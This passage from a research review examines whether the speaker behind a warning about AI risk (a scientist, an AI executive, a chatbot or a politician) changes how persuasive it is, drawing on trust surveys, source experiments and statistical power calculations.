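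Edelman's question probably measures trustworthiness more than expertise, since a friend can be honest about AI without knowing anything about it, and a source needs some of both. An earlier Edelman survey asked whom people trusted to inform them about innovations, which may bring expertise to mind. In that survey, scientists and peers tied at 74%, ahead of chief executives (51%), journalists (47%) and government leaders (45%), according to Fortune (2024). The two surveys can't show how much of the difference is due to wording, but they suggest that an experiment on AI warnings should include an ordinary person as one of the speakers, which none of the experiments described so far did.

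Zhang's experiment on Weibo included AI as a speaker, and surveys suggest that people don't trust AI much as a source. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About 26% agreed that generative AI can distinguish true from false, while 49% agreed that it can produce reliable content.

### Trust in companies to use AI responsibly

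Pollsters usually ask about companies' conduct. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its annual survey with Bentley University on business in society, reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The Future of Life Institute cites a similar April 2025 finding by the Pew Research Center that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

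The two survey questions do not show whether an AI company would be a poor source for a warning. Gallup asked about businesses in general, most of which use AI without building it, and a bank that screens loan applications with AI is a very different source from OpenAI. More importantly, neither question measures whether people believe a company's warnings. Someone who distrusts a company's conduct may still believe its warning about its own product, since the warning may come across as an admission against interest.

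### AI scientists and scientists in general

Scientists do well in surveys of trust in different professions. Nature's *The surprising truth about trust in science* (2026) cites a 2025 Edelman survey of 28 countries in which 76% of people trusted scientists, 54% trusted journalists and 49% trusted government leaders. Pew figures in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Strange New Politics of Science* also show that 76% of Americans are at least fairly confident that scientists serve the public interest.

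Scientists who work on AI may not benefit from this trust. Walter and colleagues compared views of climate scientists, AI scientists and scientists in general, using a national panel run by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Participants rated climate scientists in November 2023 and the other two groups in both February 2024 and February 2025. Each survey had between 1,538 and 1,716 participants, who rated 13 statements on a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning a more favourable view. The table shows the average scores for six of the statements.

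| Quality rated | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Findings benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall view of AI scientists to the statement that their science "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones". Agreeing with this statement lowers the score. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg Survey Finds Public Perceptions of Scientists' Credibility Slips* (2024), 59% agreed with it about AI scientists and 9% disagreed.

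AI scientists' lowest score in both years was on unintended consequences, but this explains less than Walter and colleagues imply. In 2025, AI scientists scored 0.52 points below scientists in general on unintended consequences and 0.59 points below them on trustworthiness. They scored 0.66 and 0.65 points below climate scientists on the same two measures.

Someone who agrees that AI science creates new problems already accepts part of what a warning about AI says, so they may be willing to hear it from an AI scientist despite giving AI scientists a low score. The gap in trustworthiness is a better reason to expect people to resist AI scientists' warnings. It is also more than twice the 0.26-point gap in competence, so the public's main doubt seems to be about AI scientists' honesty or motives rather than their knowledge.

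In the Annenberg surveys published in 2024, 59% of participants considered scientists trustworthy, compared with 54% for climate scientists and 28% for AI scientists. 36% had a great deal or a lot of trust in scientists to act in the best interest of "people like you", compared with 12% for AI scientists.

The phrase "scientists studying AI" doesn't specify an employer, so it is unclear whom participants had in mind. Many may have pictured engineers at a technology company. The Center for AI Safety, after all, listed the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as AI scientists. Bryson Gillette specified AI researchers at universities, who ranked first. Both results could be right if the public trusts academics who study AI but associates the label "AI scientist" with industry.

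An experiment that attributes a warning to "a scientist" could get a different result if it used "an AI scientist" instead. Researchers should at least ask a separate group beforehand how trustworthy each label sounds. They could also test both labels, along with "a university researcher who receives no money from AI companies". The last label would show whether independence makes up for distrust of the AI field.

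Liberals and conservatives differ less in their ratings of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, which may be an advantage for AI scientists. On the combined scale, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with 0.85 points for scientists in general that year and 1.32 points for climate scientists in 2023. An AI scientist might therefore be less persuasive on average than a climate scientist but have a more even effect across the political spectrum. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, lead researcher Dror Walter says that AI has not been politicised, "at least not yet".

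### How trust could change a source effect

If trust makes speakers more persuasive, a scientist's advantage should be larger among people who trust scientists more. This is an example of moderation, which means that a source effect varies with another trait. Suppose researchers measure each participant's trust in scientists and then attribute a warning either to a scientist or to an executive. They can test for moderation with the equation

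outcome = a + b(source) + c(trust) + d(source × trust)

The outcome here is support for regulating AI, from 0 to 100. Source is 1 for people who read the scientist's version and 0 for people who read the executive's. Trust is a participant's baseline trust in scientists, from 0 to 10. The other letters are numbers that the researchers estimate:

- a is the average support among people who have no trust in scientists and read the executive's version.
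- b is the source effect among people who have no trust in scientists.
- c is the difference in support that goes with each extra point of trust among people who read the executive's version.
- d is the amount by which the source effect grows with each extra point of trust.

The source effect at any level of trust is b + d × trust. If d is zero, the scientist has the same advantage or disadvantage at every level of trust. If d is positive, the scientist does better among people with more trust.

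In an invented example, a is 50, b is −4, and c and d are both 1. Half the participants have a trust score of 2, and the other half have 8.

| Trust in scientists | Support after executive's version | Support after scientist's version | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52 | 50 | −2 |
| 8 | 58 | 62 | 4 |

Relative to the executive, the scientist lowers support by 2 points in one half of the sample and raises it by 4 in the other. The average source effect is only 1 point, so reporting it alone would hide both effects. The value of b, −4, can also be misleading because it is the source effect for people with a trust score of zero, and nobody in the sample has that score. Subtracting the average trust score of 5 from everyone's score before the analysis would make b equal to the average source effect of 1.

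The same table shows how researchers can overestimate moderation. Among people who read the scientist's version, support for regulation is 12 points higher for those with high trust than for those with low trust. But the gap is 6 points among people who read the executive's version, so only the other 6 points can be due to moderation. Chapman and Li ran into this problem when they compared internationalists with other people who had read the same international sources.

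A positive d wouldn't prove that trust itself makes the scientist more persuasive, because the researchers randomly assigned the speaker but not the participants' trust, and people who trust scientists differ from others in many ways. Eom and colleagues, for example, scored survey participants on the "cultural authority of science", which combines trust in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions and a belief that science benefits society. Support for research involving AI was 75% among high scorers and 50% among low scorers. An apparent effect of trust in scientists could therefore come from enthusiasm for technology.

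Trust in science was much less closely related to worry. Among people with high trust scores, 48% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those with moderate scores and 53% of those with low scores. The people most likely to listen to a scientist are therefore not already much more worried than everyone else, so a scientist's warning could still affect them.

The result can depend on which speakers participants rate for trust and when they are asked. Someone who gives both scientists and executives a score of 8 has little reason to prefer the scientist, so researchers could replace trust in scientists in the equation with the difference between the two scores. Asking about trust immediately before the warning may make participants think about the speaker more than they otherwise would, and so exaggerate d. Hovland and Weiss reduced this risk by asking five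 days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey.

### Tests with AI warnings

Three experiments attributed the same messages about AI risks to different speakers, but none has a published estimate of how much baseline trust moderates the source effect (d). Mitts and Raviv's abstract gives no results. Zhang's data on trust in science would allow an estimate, but Zhang had only 635 participants for six sources, and detecting moderation takes far more participants than detecting an average source effect. Brodeur and colleagues have a larger sample and are in the best position to run the test, which they left for future work.

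Two related findings concern attitudes toward scientists, though neither came from comparing speakers. In Kim's experiment, trust in scientists changed how readers responded to two kinds of evidence about flooding. In the experiments on socially good AI, opinions of how well scientists work together changed the effect of a message.

Zhang and Dafoe's survey also included an experiment with well-known speakers. Participants read one of three short news articles about an AI arms race between the United States and China, or none. One article quoted a national security official who wanted more American investment. The other two quoted either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking, who both warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. Only the Musk article detectably changed opinion, by reducing support for investment in military AI. But the articles also differed in their arguments,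 with Hawking's appealing to the common good of humanity. The survey's trust questions covered organisations, so they could not show whether people who trusted Musk or Hawking responded more strongly.

The best current evidence on whether stated trust predicts persuasion is the average result from Brodeur and colleagues. Their control group trusted scientists far more than news media, yet the science and news versions of each message changed beliefs about the environment by almost the same amount. The news version may also have sounded scientific, but a source that people say they trust far more need not be much more persuasive.

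### Trust and support for regulation

Surveys can also show whether people who trust an institution support different policies from those who don't. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults conducted from May to July 2023. The two outcomes were support for slowing AI development and support for bans on developing AI smarter than humans, building the data centres needed to train it and creating sentient AI. The analysis compared people who differed in one kind of trust but had the same level of the others and similar demographic traits.

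Each additional standard deviation (SD) of trust in government was associated with 0.23 SD more support for slowing AI and 0.20 SD more support for bans. Each additional SD of trust in AI companies was associated with 0.27 SD less support for slowing AI and 0.11 SD less support for bans. Perceived risk, which included the belief that AI is likely to cause human extinction, was more strongly associated with support for slowing AI (0.49 SD) and for bans (0.59 SD). Controlling for perceived risk reduced the associations with trust in government to 0.16 and 0.12 SD.

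The measure of trust in government averages three questions, two of which are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone could answer yes to both and still think that governments lie. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the relationship shrank to 0.09 SD for each outcome.

Before any adjustment, people who trusted governments more were less likely to favour slowing AI (correlation −0.28). The sign changes after adjustment because these people also tended to trust AI companies (correlation 0.68) and AI systems (0.62), and both kinds of trust go with less support for a slowdown. In the model with the single question, the relationships with support for slowing AI were 0.09 for trust in government, −0.21 for trust in companies and −0.38 for trust in AI systems. Together these figures imply a raw correlation of 0.09 − (0.21 × 0.68) − (0.38 × 0.62),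 or about −0.29, close to the observed −0.28.

These numbers don't measure source effects, because participants did not read a warning from a government or a company. In the equation above, they correspond to c, the relationship between trust and the outcome when the source stays the same. Estimating b and d requires an experiment. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test causation. It could run in the opposite direction, since someone who wants to slow AI down may come to distrust the companies speeding it up.

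The relationship could even mislead people about which speakers to choose. Americans who trust AI companies are less likely to support a slowdown, so c is negative for trust in companies. But d could still be positive, because these people may be the most willing to believe a company that warns about its own technology, and more of them are still unpersuaded. People who distrust companies may dismiss the same warning as marketing, and many already favour regulation. A campaigner who avoided company executives because the public distrusts them might therefore exclude the speakers most likely to persuade opponents of regulation.

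## Source experiments on other subjects

Researchers have also run source experiments on energy, climate policy, science news and economics. Changing the speaker often had no detectable effect, but telling people that a chatbot was biased against their party reduced its influence on them by more than a quarter.

### Four messengers for a heat pump

Hafner, Elmes and Read (2017), in *Exploring the Role of Messenger Effects and Feedback Frames in Promoting Uptake*, ran the heating experiment that Brodeur and colleagues cite to support their own result. They asked 493 adults in the UK to imagine choosing between a gas boiler for £1,200 and an energy-efficient heat pump for £4,000. Some participants read that the heat pump would cut their monthly bills by a third, from £150 to £100, and others read that it would cut carbon emissions by a third. The information came from a neighbour, a government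 leaflet, the participant's energy company or a doorstep visitor from the consumer organisation Which?, or it had no named source.

Among people who read about money, 53% chose the heat pump, compared with 39% of those who read about emissions. The messenger had no significant effect on this choice (p = 0.76) or on whether participants would consider a heat pump in real life (p = 0.21). Yet participants rated Which? higher than the neighbour on five-point scales for trustworthiness (an average of 3.84 compared with 3.27) and knowledge (3.73 compared with 3.06).

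This is weaker evidence against a messenger effect than it looks. About 245 people read each kind of content, but only about 100 heard from each messenger, so the 95% interval for the difference between two messengers extends about 14 percentage points either side of the estimate, which is as large as the entire effect of content. Each messenger also used a different channel. If people respect Which? but dislike doorstep callers, the two effects could have cancelled out.

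Hafner and colleagues suggest that participants ignored the messenger because a £4,000 purchase made them think hard about the information. They cite a review by Wilson and Sherrell, who found 12 studies that varied how closely people had to engage with a message. The source had a significant effect only when people were not very engaged. Hafner and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the heating experiment didn't measure engagement, and its participants didn't spend any money.

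The result would carry over to AI only if readers could judge a warning by its content. The speaker could matter more for AI because few people can check a claim that AI might escape human control, while anyone can compare two heating bills, and because people don't have to pay anything when they answer a survey about AI.

Hafner and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment by Craig and McCann in which advice on saving energy came from either a public commission or the electricity company Con Edison. The more trusted source was associated with more requests for information and greater energy savings. User-Centred Energy Systems TCP's *Constructive narratives for home heat decarbonisation* (2026) concludes that the messenger's identity matters less than clear and transparent information, but adds that installers, technical advisers and other households are pivotal in building trust.

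### Party endorsements of climate policy

None of the messengers for the heat pump was a politician. Political scientists have found that speakers who belong to a party have more influence. In *Elite influence on public attitudes about climate policy*, Van Boven and Sherman review evidence that cues from politicians and other elites can lead people to support or oppose a climate policy beyond what their ideology and concern about the climate would predict. In experiments, Democrats and Republicans supported the same policy more when their own party's politicians backed it than when the other party's did.

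Van Boven and Sherman propose that endorsements influence people by conveying a social norm. A Republican who learns that Republican leaders support a carbon tax also learns what other Republicans are likely to think of it. A scientist's endorsement carries less of this information, which may be why politicians' names can have large effects even when nobody considers the politicians experts.

*What Shapes Public Acceptance of Climate Change Mitigation Policies*, by Rinscheid, Pianta and Weber, studied endorsements by parties and other stakeholders with 1,520 US residents. The sample was close to census figures on income and age, but only 44.7% were men. It would be useful to include both kinds of endorser in experiments on AI, where companies, scientists and campaign groups have so far been more prominent than parties. Researchers should also test whether each endorser's effect depends on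 how much people trust that endorser.

The findings on parties would apply to AI warnings only if people saw AI regulation as a partisan matter. Verasight's experiment with Bernie Sanders's name suggests that a politician can make a particular AI proposal partisan. A warning from a scientist with no known politics gives readers no partisan cue.

### Two predictions about an AI executive

An AI executive's warning is harder to predict, because readers can draw opposite conclusions from the executive's financial interest.

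The first prediction is that people will believe the warning more because it goes against the source's interest. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) explain the reasoning with the example of a politician addressing environmentalists. Listeners expect a pro-environmental speech, since it would win votes. If the politician argues the opposite, they assume that the merits of the case outweighed self-interest. Petty and colleagues write that research has consistently found that listeners trust such speakers more and consider their messages more valid. By the same reasoning, a warning from someone who sells AI must be sincere, because that person has an interest in calling AI safe.

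The second prediction is that readers take the warning as promotion. Warning that a product could end civilisation implies that it is powerful, which may impress investors and customers. A company might also welcome regulation that its smaller competitors can't afford to comply with. A reader who suspects either motive would expect the executive to give the warning whether or not the danger was real, and so would learn little from it.

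Both predictions follow from one rule. A warning should raise a reader's belief in a danger to the extent that the speaker is more likely to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of warning if danger is real ÷ chance of warning if it isn't)

In an invented example, a reader starts with a 20% belief that AI poses a serious danger, which is odds of 1 to 4.

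| Speaker, as the reader sees them | Chance of warning if danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Belief after warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Executive who loses by warning | 40% | 5% | 67% |
| Executive who gains by warning | 60% | 50% | 23% |

The executive is more persuasive than the scientist in the second row and has almost no influence in the third, although the warning is the same. If half of an experiment's participants held one view of the executive and half held the other, their average belief would be 45%, close to the 50% for the scientist.

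Which view readers take may depend on what they already think about AI. PsyPost's *Persuasive messages with ulterior motives are more effective* describes experiments in which participants knew that a speaker had an ulterior motive. They trusted an economist more if they shared the economist's opinion. In another scenario, participants were more likely to suspect the motives of a laptop salesperson who mentioned no drawbacks, which fits the first prediction. But people who already liked the brand trusted the sales pitch more than others did, even when they were aware of the motive. If AI warnings work the same way, people who already fear AI will overlook the executive's ulterior motive, while the sceptics whom the warning is meant to persuade will hold it against the executive.

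Researchers could test the two predictions by varying what participants learn about the company's motive. One group would read that the company expects its warning to reduce sales, and another that the warning helped it raise money. Researchers could also present the same text as either a press release or a leaked internal email, since an executive writing privately to colleagues is presumably not trying to impress the public. Hafner and colleagues cite a 1962 experiment by Walster and Festinger in which a message was more persuasive when people believed they had overheard it by accident.

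### Critics with a vested interest

van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, tested how much a vested interest costs a speaker. Across three experiments, 105 Australian psychology students, 110 people from 22 countries and 105 Australian adults each read 16 short news articles. In each article, a scientist made a claim about a politically neutral subject, such as the altitude at which a species of bird flies, and a second expert called the findings "debatable".

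Van Antwerpen and colleagues varied whether the critic worked in the relevant field and whether the critic had a vested interest. For example, the critic of one claim was a biomedical scientist at either a university or a company that makes weight-loss pills. They rotated the versions so that each article appeared equally often in each one, which Liu and colleagues did not do with their Weibo posts.

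Participants rated their belief in the original claim from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher belief was when the critic had a weakness.

| Sample | Critic from the wrong field | Critic with a vested interest |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| International online sample | 0.30 | Not significant |
| Australian adults | 0.46 | Not significant |

The source's expertise affected belief in every sample, by 0.14 to 0.32 SD. A vested interest affected belief only among the students, and mainly among those who scored well on a test of scientific knowledge.

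In the third experiment, Australian adults rated critics with a vested interest less trustworthy than those without one (3.96 against 4.95), but they didn't discount the criticism itself. Hovland and Weiss found the same pattern with their article on cinemas. An AI executive who seems self-interested might likewise lose credibility but still make readers more worried.

The results call for caution, partly because many participants may have overlooked the critics' vested interests. When asked whether each critic had one, they answered correctly for about 12 of the 16 articles, compared with about 14 for expertise. Some of the interests, such as a commitment to a rival theory, were also less obvious than an AI company's stake in AI. The statistical analysis also assumes that participants do not differ in how strongly they respond to a critic's expertise and interests, which can make p-values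 too low.

More importantly, these critics had an interest in saying what they did, like an executive who calls AI safe or one whose warning looks like promotion. No one in the experiments spoke against their own interest, so the experiments can't test the first prediction.

### An AI author and a human author

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* gives the most precise estimate of a source effect near zero, and vested interests play little part in the experiment. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read one of four messages of about 100 words, on geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all four, and the researchers corrected the factual errors.

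On a scale from 0 to 100, the messages moved support towards their position by an average of 9.7 points. The average was 9.4 points for messages labelled as coming from an expert AI model, 10.7 for those labelled as coming from a human policy expert and 9.4 for those with no label. After adjustment for participants' earlier answers, the AI label reduced persuasion by 1.0 point compared with the human label, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 2.9 points to an increase of 0.8. The source effect was therefore probably less than a third of the message effect. The interval in the heating experiment was too wide to support this conclusion.

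Participants did notice the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it. Judging by Kumkale and colleagues' results, participants' weak opinions on these subjects should also have made a source effect more likely.

The result is relevant to AI warnings because the message on geoengineering was itself a warning about a technology. It argued that deliberately altering the climate was too risky to consider. However, it also cited scientific studies, an international report and a named climate scientist. The prompt had asked GPT-4o to include two expert sources and a quotation from an expert in every message. Readers who doubted the AI author could still rely on these sources, just as readers of Brodeur and colleagues' news article could assume that a scientist had calculated the figures. Both labels also described the author as an expert trained in US policy.

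An AI warning can be expected to produce the same result only if it contains its own evidence and readers consider every speaker competent. The *Statement on AI Risk* doesn't meet the first condition, because it gives no argument and the main reason to believe it is its list of signatories.

Some readers may also differ from the average. Among older participants, the AI label reduced persuasion by 3.1 points compared with the human label (95% interval 0.5 to 5.8). The researchers tested five background characteristics and found a difference only for age, so the finding needs replication.

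### A chatbot accused of political bias

Telling people that an author is an AI may matter less than telling them which side it favors. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one of these views with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their mind without making anything up.

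Before the conversation, a computer randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The control group read nothing. The second group read that AI systems can be biased, but not in which direction. The third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political side they opposed. The fourth read the same text and facts about Sam Altman's politics, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Republicans in this group read about a $200,000 donation to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read about a $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

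Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale in the control group but by only 0.86 in the fourth group, so the strongest message about bias cut persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). Without the material on Altman, the reduction was 23%. The general warning about bias had no detectable effect, which suggests participants reacted to an opponent rather than an unreliable source. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%.

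Participants who had read the strongest message wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as people defending their political side. ChatGPT's messages also differed across groups because it was answering different objections. The 28% includes any effect of these differences, whereas an experiment with a fixed text would measure only the reaction to the source.

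This experiment differs from the labelling experiment partly in its wording. Participants in the labelling experiment were told in a few words that the author was an expert AI model, while DiGiuseppe and Robison gave theirs a full paragraph of reasons for distrust just before the conversation. The large reduction may also depend on how persuasive ChatGPT was without the warning. It changed views by 0.84 SD in the control group, so a 28% reduction was easy to detect. A 28% reduction in the effect of Brodeur and colleagues' warning on support for regulation would be less than 0.03 SD.

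The result would carry over only if readers saw the person giving the AI warning as a political opponent. This could easily happen, since DiGiuseppe and Robison used true statements about Altman, who signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, to link him to either party. An experiment that attributes a warning to him may therefore get different results depending on which of his donations has been in the news.

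They also found no evidence that the effect depended on how much participants already trusted AI. This is another reason not to assume that baseline trust predicts who will respond to a source.

### When the speaker seems to matter

In most of these experiments, the speaker mattered little when the message contained its own evidence and readers did not see any of the speakers as an opponent. The speaker mattered more when readers did see one as an opponent, as in the experiments on party endorsements and on ChatGPT's bias. Expertise also mattered when the message gave no reasons, as in van Antwerpen and colleagues' articles, where critics merely called a finding debatable. If AI warnings follow this pattern, a scientist should have the greatest advantage over other speakers when the warning is short and unexplained, and a smaller one when it gives facts that readers can assess.

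Some results don't fit this pattern. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* describes an experiment with about 540 people, in which corrections of health misinformation came from a chatbot, a health authority or an unspecified source. The source significantly affected how far people endorsed the correction (p = 0.004), even though none of the three is an obvious opponent. The published figures imply a gap of 0.3 to 0.35 SD between the most and least persuasive sources. This is slightly more than the 0.25 SD gained by acknowledging both sides of the argument, so content didn't matter more than the source in this experiment.

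Expertise doesn't always increase credibility either. In one of the studies in *Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility*, 182 people read about preparing for natural disasters. They perceived a very large difference in the authors' expertise (6.13 against 3.71) but found the messages equally credible. As the title indicates, academic expertise did increase credibility, so the kind of expertise may matter.

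*Who do we follow online*, an experiment on digital health messages, found the largest exception. Messages from a single named sender increased compliance by 13 to 17 percentage points compared with messages from a vague collection of sources. People were also 11 to 16 points more likely to comply when the message came from someone close to them than from a professional expert. Messages attributed to a neighbour had no such advantage in Hafner and colleagues' study, but a neighbour may not be a friend. People may also follow a relative's health advice partly to please them. To test whether closeness also matters for AI warnings, researchers could ask participants to name a friend or relative at the start of the survey and later attribute the warning to that person.

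## What these experiments can and cannot show

Experiments on AI warnings have settled little, partly because their samples are small. If scientists are slightly more persuasive than executives, an experiment with a few hundred participants will usually miss the difference. Larger samples would not solve every problem, because changing the speaker's name also changes what readers assume about the warning, and survey participants don't come across warnings as they normally would.

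### The smallest effect a sample can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would find, conventionally in 80% of repetitions. Researchers call this 80% power.

Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 1. The average of a group of n people then has a standard error of √(1/n), and the difference between the averages of two such groups has a standard error of √(1/n + 1/n), or √(2/n). An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all estimates would fall short of this threshold by chance, so the study would have only 50% power. For 80% of estimates to pass, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Adding 1.96 and 0.84 gives 2.8:

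minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/n) SD

*Power Rules* (Rainey 2025) gives a multiplier of 2.5 instead of 2.8, which suits a one-sided test. A one-sided test would be the wrong choice for most source experiments on AI, because a finding that executives are more persuasive than scientists would be at least as interesting as the reverse.

The table shows the formula's results for Zhang's experiment on Weibo and the electricity experiment by Brodeur and colleagues. The last column gives how often each comparison would detect a true source effect of 0.1 SD.

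| Comparison | People per group | Minimum detectable effect | Chance of detecting 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of Zhang's 12 cells | 53 | 0.54 SD | 8% |
| Two of Zhang's six sources | 106 | 0.38 SD | 11% |
| Scientist and news versions of the electricity warning | About 430 | 0.19 SD | 31% |
| Scientist and news versions, both messages pooled | About 857 | 0.14 SD | 54% |

The pooled comparison has the most statistical power, but it combines good and bad news about AI. It therefore tests whether scientists are more persuasive about AI in general, not whether they are more persuasive when they warn about it.

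A finding of "no difference" in a small sample can be weak evidence that the source doesn't matter. If two of Zhang's sources had the same average, the 95% interval for the source effect would still run from −0.27 to 0.27 SD. Zhang could therefore miss a source effect larger than the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction, which raised belief in an AI catastrophe by roughly 0.2 SD. In the pooled comparison, the same result would give an interval of −0.09 to 0.09 SD, which is much better evidence that the source hardly matters. Researchers should decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, and claim that there is no meaningful difference only if the interval excludes anything larger.

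Significant results from small samples are also misleading. With 53 people in each cell, an estimate has to exceed 0.38 SD in either direction to be significant. If the true effect is 0.1 SD, every significant estimate is at least 3.8 times as large as the true effect, and about one in 12 favours the wrong speaker.

### Why moderation needs more people

Testing whether a scientist's advantage depends on trust requires a much larger sample than measuring the advantage itself. Suppose researchers divide participants into halves with low and high trust in scientists, estimate the source effect in each half, and subtract one estimate from the other. Halving the number of people multiplies the standard error of each estimate by √2. Subtracting the estimates multiplies it by √2 again, so the difference has twice the standard error of the source effect in the whole sample.

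The minimum detectable effect also doubles. If Brodeur and colleagues ran the analyses by trust that they left for future work, they could reliably detect a difference in the source effect between people with low and high trust if it were at least 0.27 SD with both messages pooled, or 0.38 SD for the warning alone. The average source effect on beliefs about the environment was close to zero, so they would probably find such a difference for those beliefs only if the two groups reacted in opposite directions.

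How many more people a study needs to detect a difference between groups depends on how large that difference is relative to the average effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), considers a difference half as large as the average effect. For example, a scientist might have an advantage of 0.15 SD among people with low trust and 0.25 SD among people with high trust, so the average is 0.2 SD and the difference is 0.1 SD. Because the difference is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, the sample has to be 4², or 16, times as large. A study with 80% power to detect the average effect would have only 10% power to detect the difference, and statistically significant estimates of the difference would be more than three times too large on average.

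The factor of 16 does not always apply, as Gelman explains in a follow-up (2023). If the two source effects were 0.1 and 0.3 SD, detecting the difference between them would take four times as many people as detecting their average. If they were 0 and 0.4 SD, it would take the same number. When two groups react in opposite directions, moderation can be easier to detect than the average effect. In the earlier invented example, with source effects of −2 and 4 points, the difference is six times the average effect, so detecting it takes only a ninth as many people.

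The behavioural science blog Data Colada makes a similar calculation. If detecting an effect in one group takes 100 people, and the effect is 70% smaller in a second group, showing that the groups differ takes 800 people.

It is hard to know which pattern to expect for AI. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016) drew on 20 survey experiments about political information and found similar effects for different kinds of people. If source effects are similarly uniform, moderation by trust will be very hard to detect. But those experiments concerned information, and a politician's name can attract one party's voters and repel the other's. Large moderation is therefore more plausible for a senator than for a scientist with no known politics.

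### What else changes with the speaker

Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess pointed out that the two speakers in the classical design differ in many ways at once, and a larger sample would not solve this problem. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) analyse a general version of it in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they lead readers to different beliefs about the feature under study but not about anything else that might affect their answers. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because readers use the text to guess at details it leaves out.

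Dafoe and colleagues showed this with 3,080 Americans in 2015. Participants read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and was described as either a democracy or not a democracy. Those who read that it was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. If they were less willing to attack it, any of these beliefs could have been the reason. Asking participants to think about the situation in general terms did not reduce these differences. Describing the country's trade and alliances reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but not on religion, race or wealth.

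Readers who see an AI warning attributed to an executive may assume that the executive has seen unpublished test results, wants publicity or favours a particular party. If the same warning is attributed to a scientist, they may assume that it is based on published research and that the scientist has no stake in sales. The source effect combines the effects of all these assumptions.

A campaigner deciding whose name to put at the top of an open letter wants to know how the public will react to that name, and the public will make the same assumptions as the participants. Dafoe and colleagues call this kind of effect informational, because the text in the experiment is also what people would encounter in real life. An experiment that removed readers' assumptions about executives would be less useful to the campaigner.

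Changing the named source can change several of a reader's beliefs at once, which is a flaw if researchers want to explain the result. Suppose a warning is less persuasive when attributed to an executive than to a scientist. The experiment would support choosing the scientist, but it would not show that people discount executives because they profit from AI. That claim is about what Dafoe and colleagues call an epistemic effect, the effect of one belief while the others stay the same.

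To help explain why the source matters, researchers can ask participants what they assumed about the speaker's evidence, income and politics, preferably using a separate sample so that the questions don't influence the main results. They can also state the suspected assumption in every version, an approach that Acharya, Blackwell and Sen analyse in *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments*. If every version says that the speaker belongs to no political party, and the scientist's warning still has a different effect from the executive's, assumptions about party probably don't explain the difference. This only works for details that participants will believe, and few would believe that an AI executive has no financial interest in AI.

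Dafoe and colleagues' solution is to build a chance event into the story. In one experiment on subsidised childcare, an employee won or lost a place in a lottery, so the result revealed little about the kind of company. To test the effect of money on an AI warning, researchers could describe a university scientist who applied for a grant from an AI company that chose the winners by lot. Half of the participants would read that the scientist won and half that the scientist lost, and then all would read the same warning. The two versions of the scientist should seem alike except for the money. The result would apply only to scientists with company grants, and not to executives, whose stake in AI is much larger. The childcare lottery also reduced differences in participants' other assumptions but did not remove them, possibly because participants told of a win assumed that more places were available.

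### Famous names and unlikely words

Researchers can attribute a warning to a generic source such as "an AI scientist" or to a named person such as Geoffrey Hinton. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated three political science experiments with different amounts of detail. Endorsements from real, well-known people had stronger effects than endorsements from obscure or invented ones. An experiment with generic labels may therefore underestimate the effect of a warning from a famous scientist or executive.

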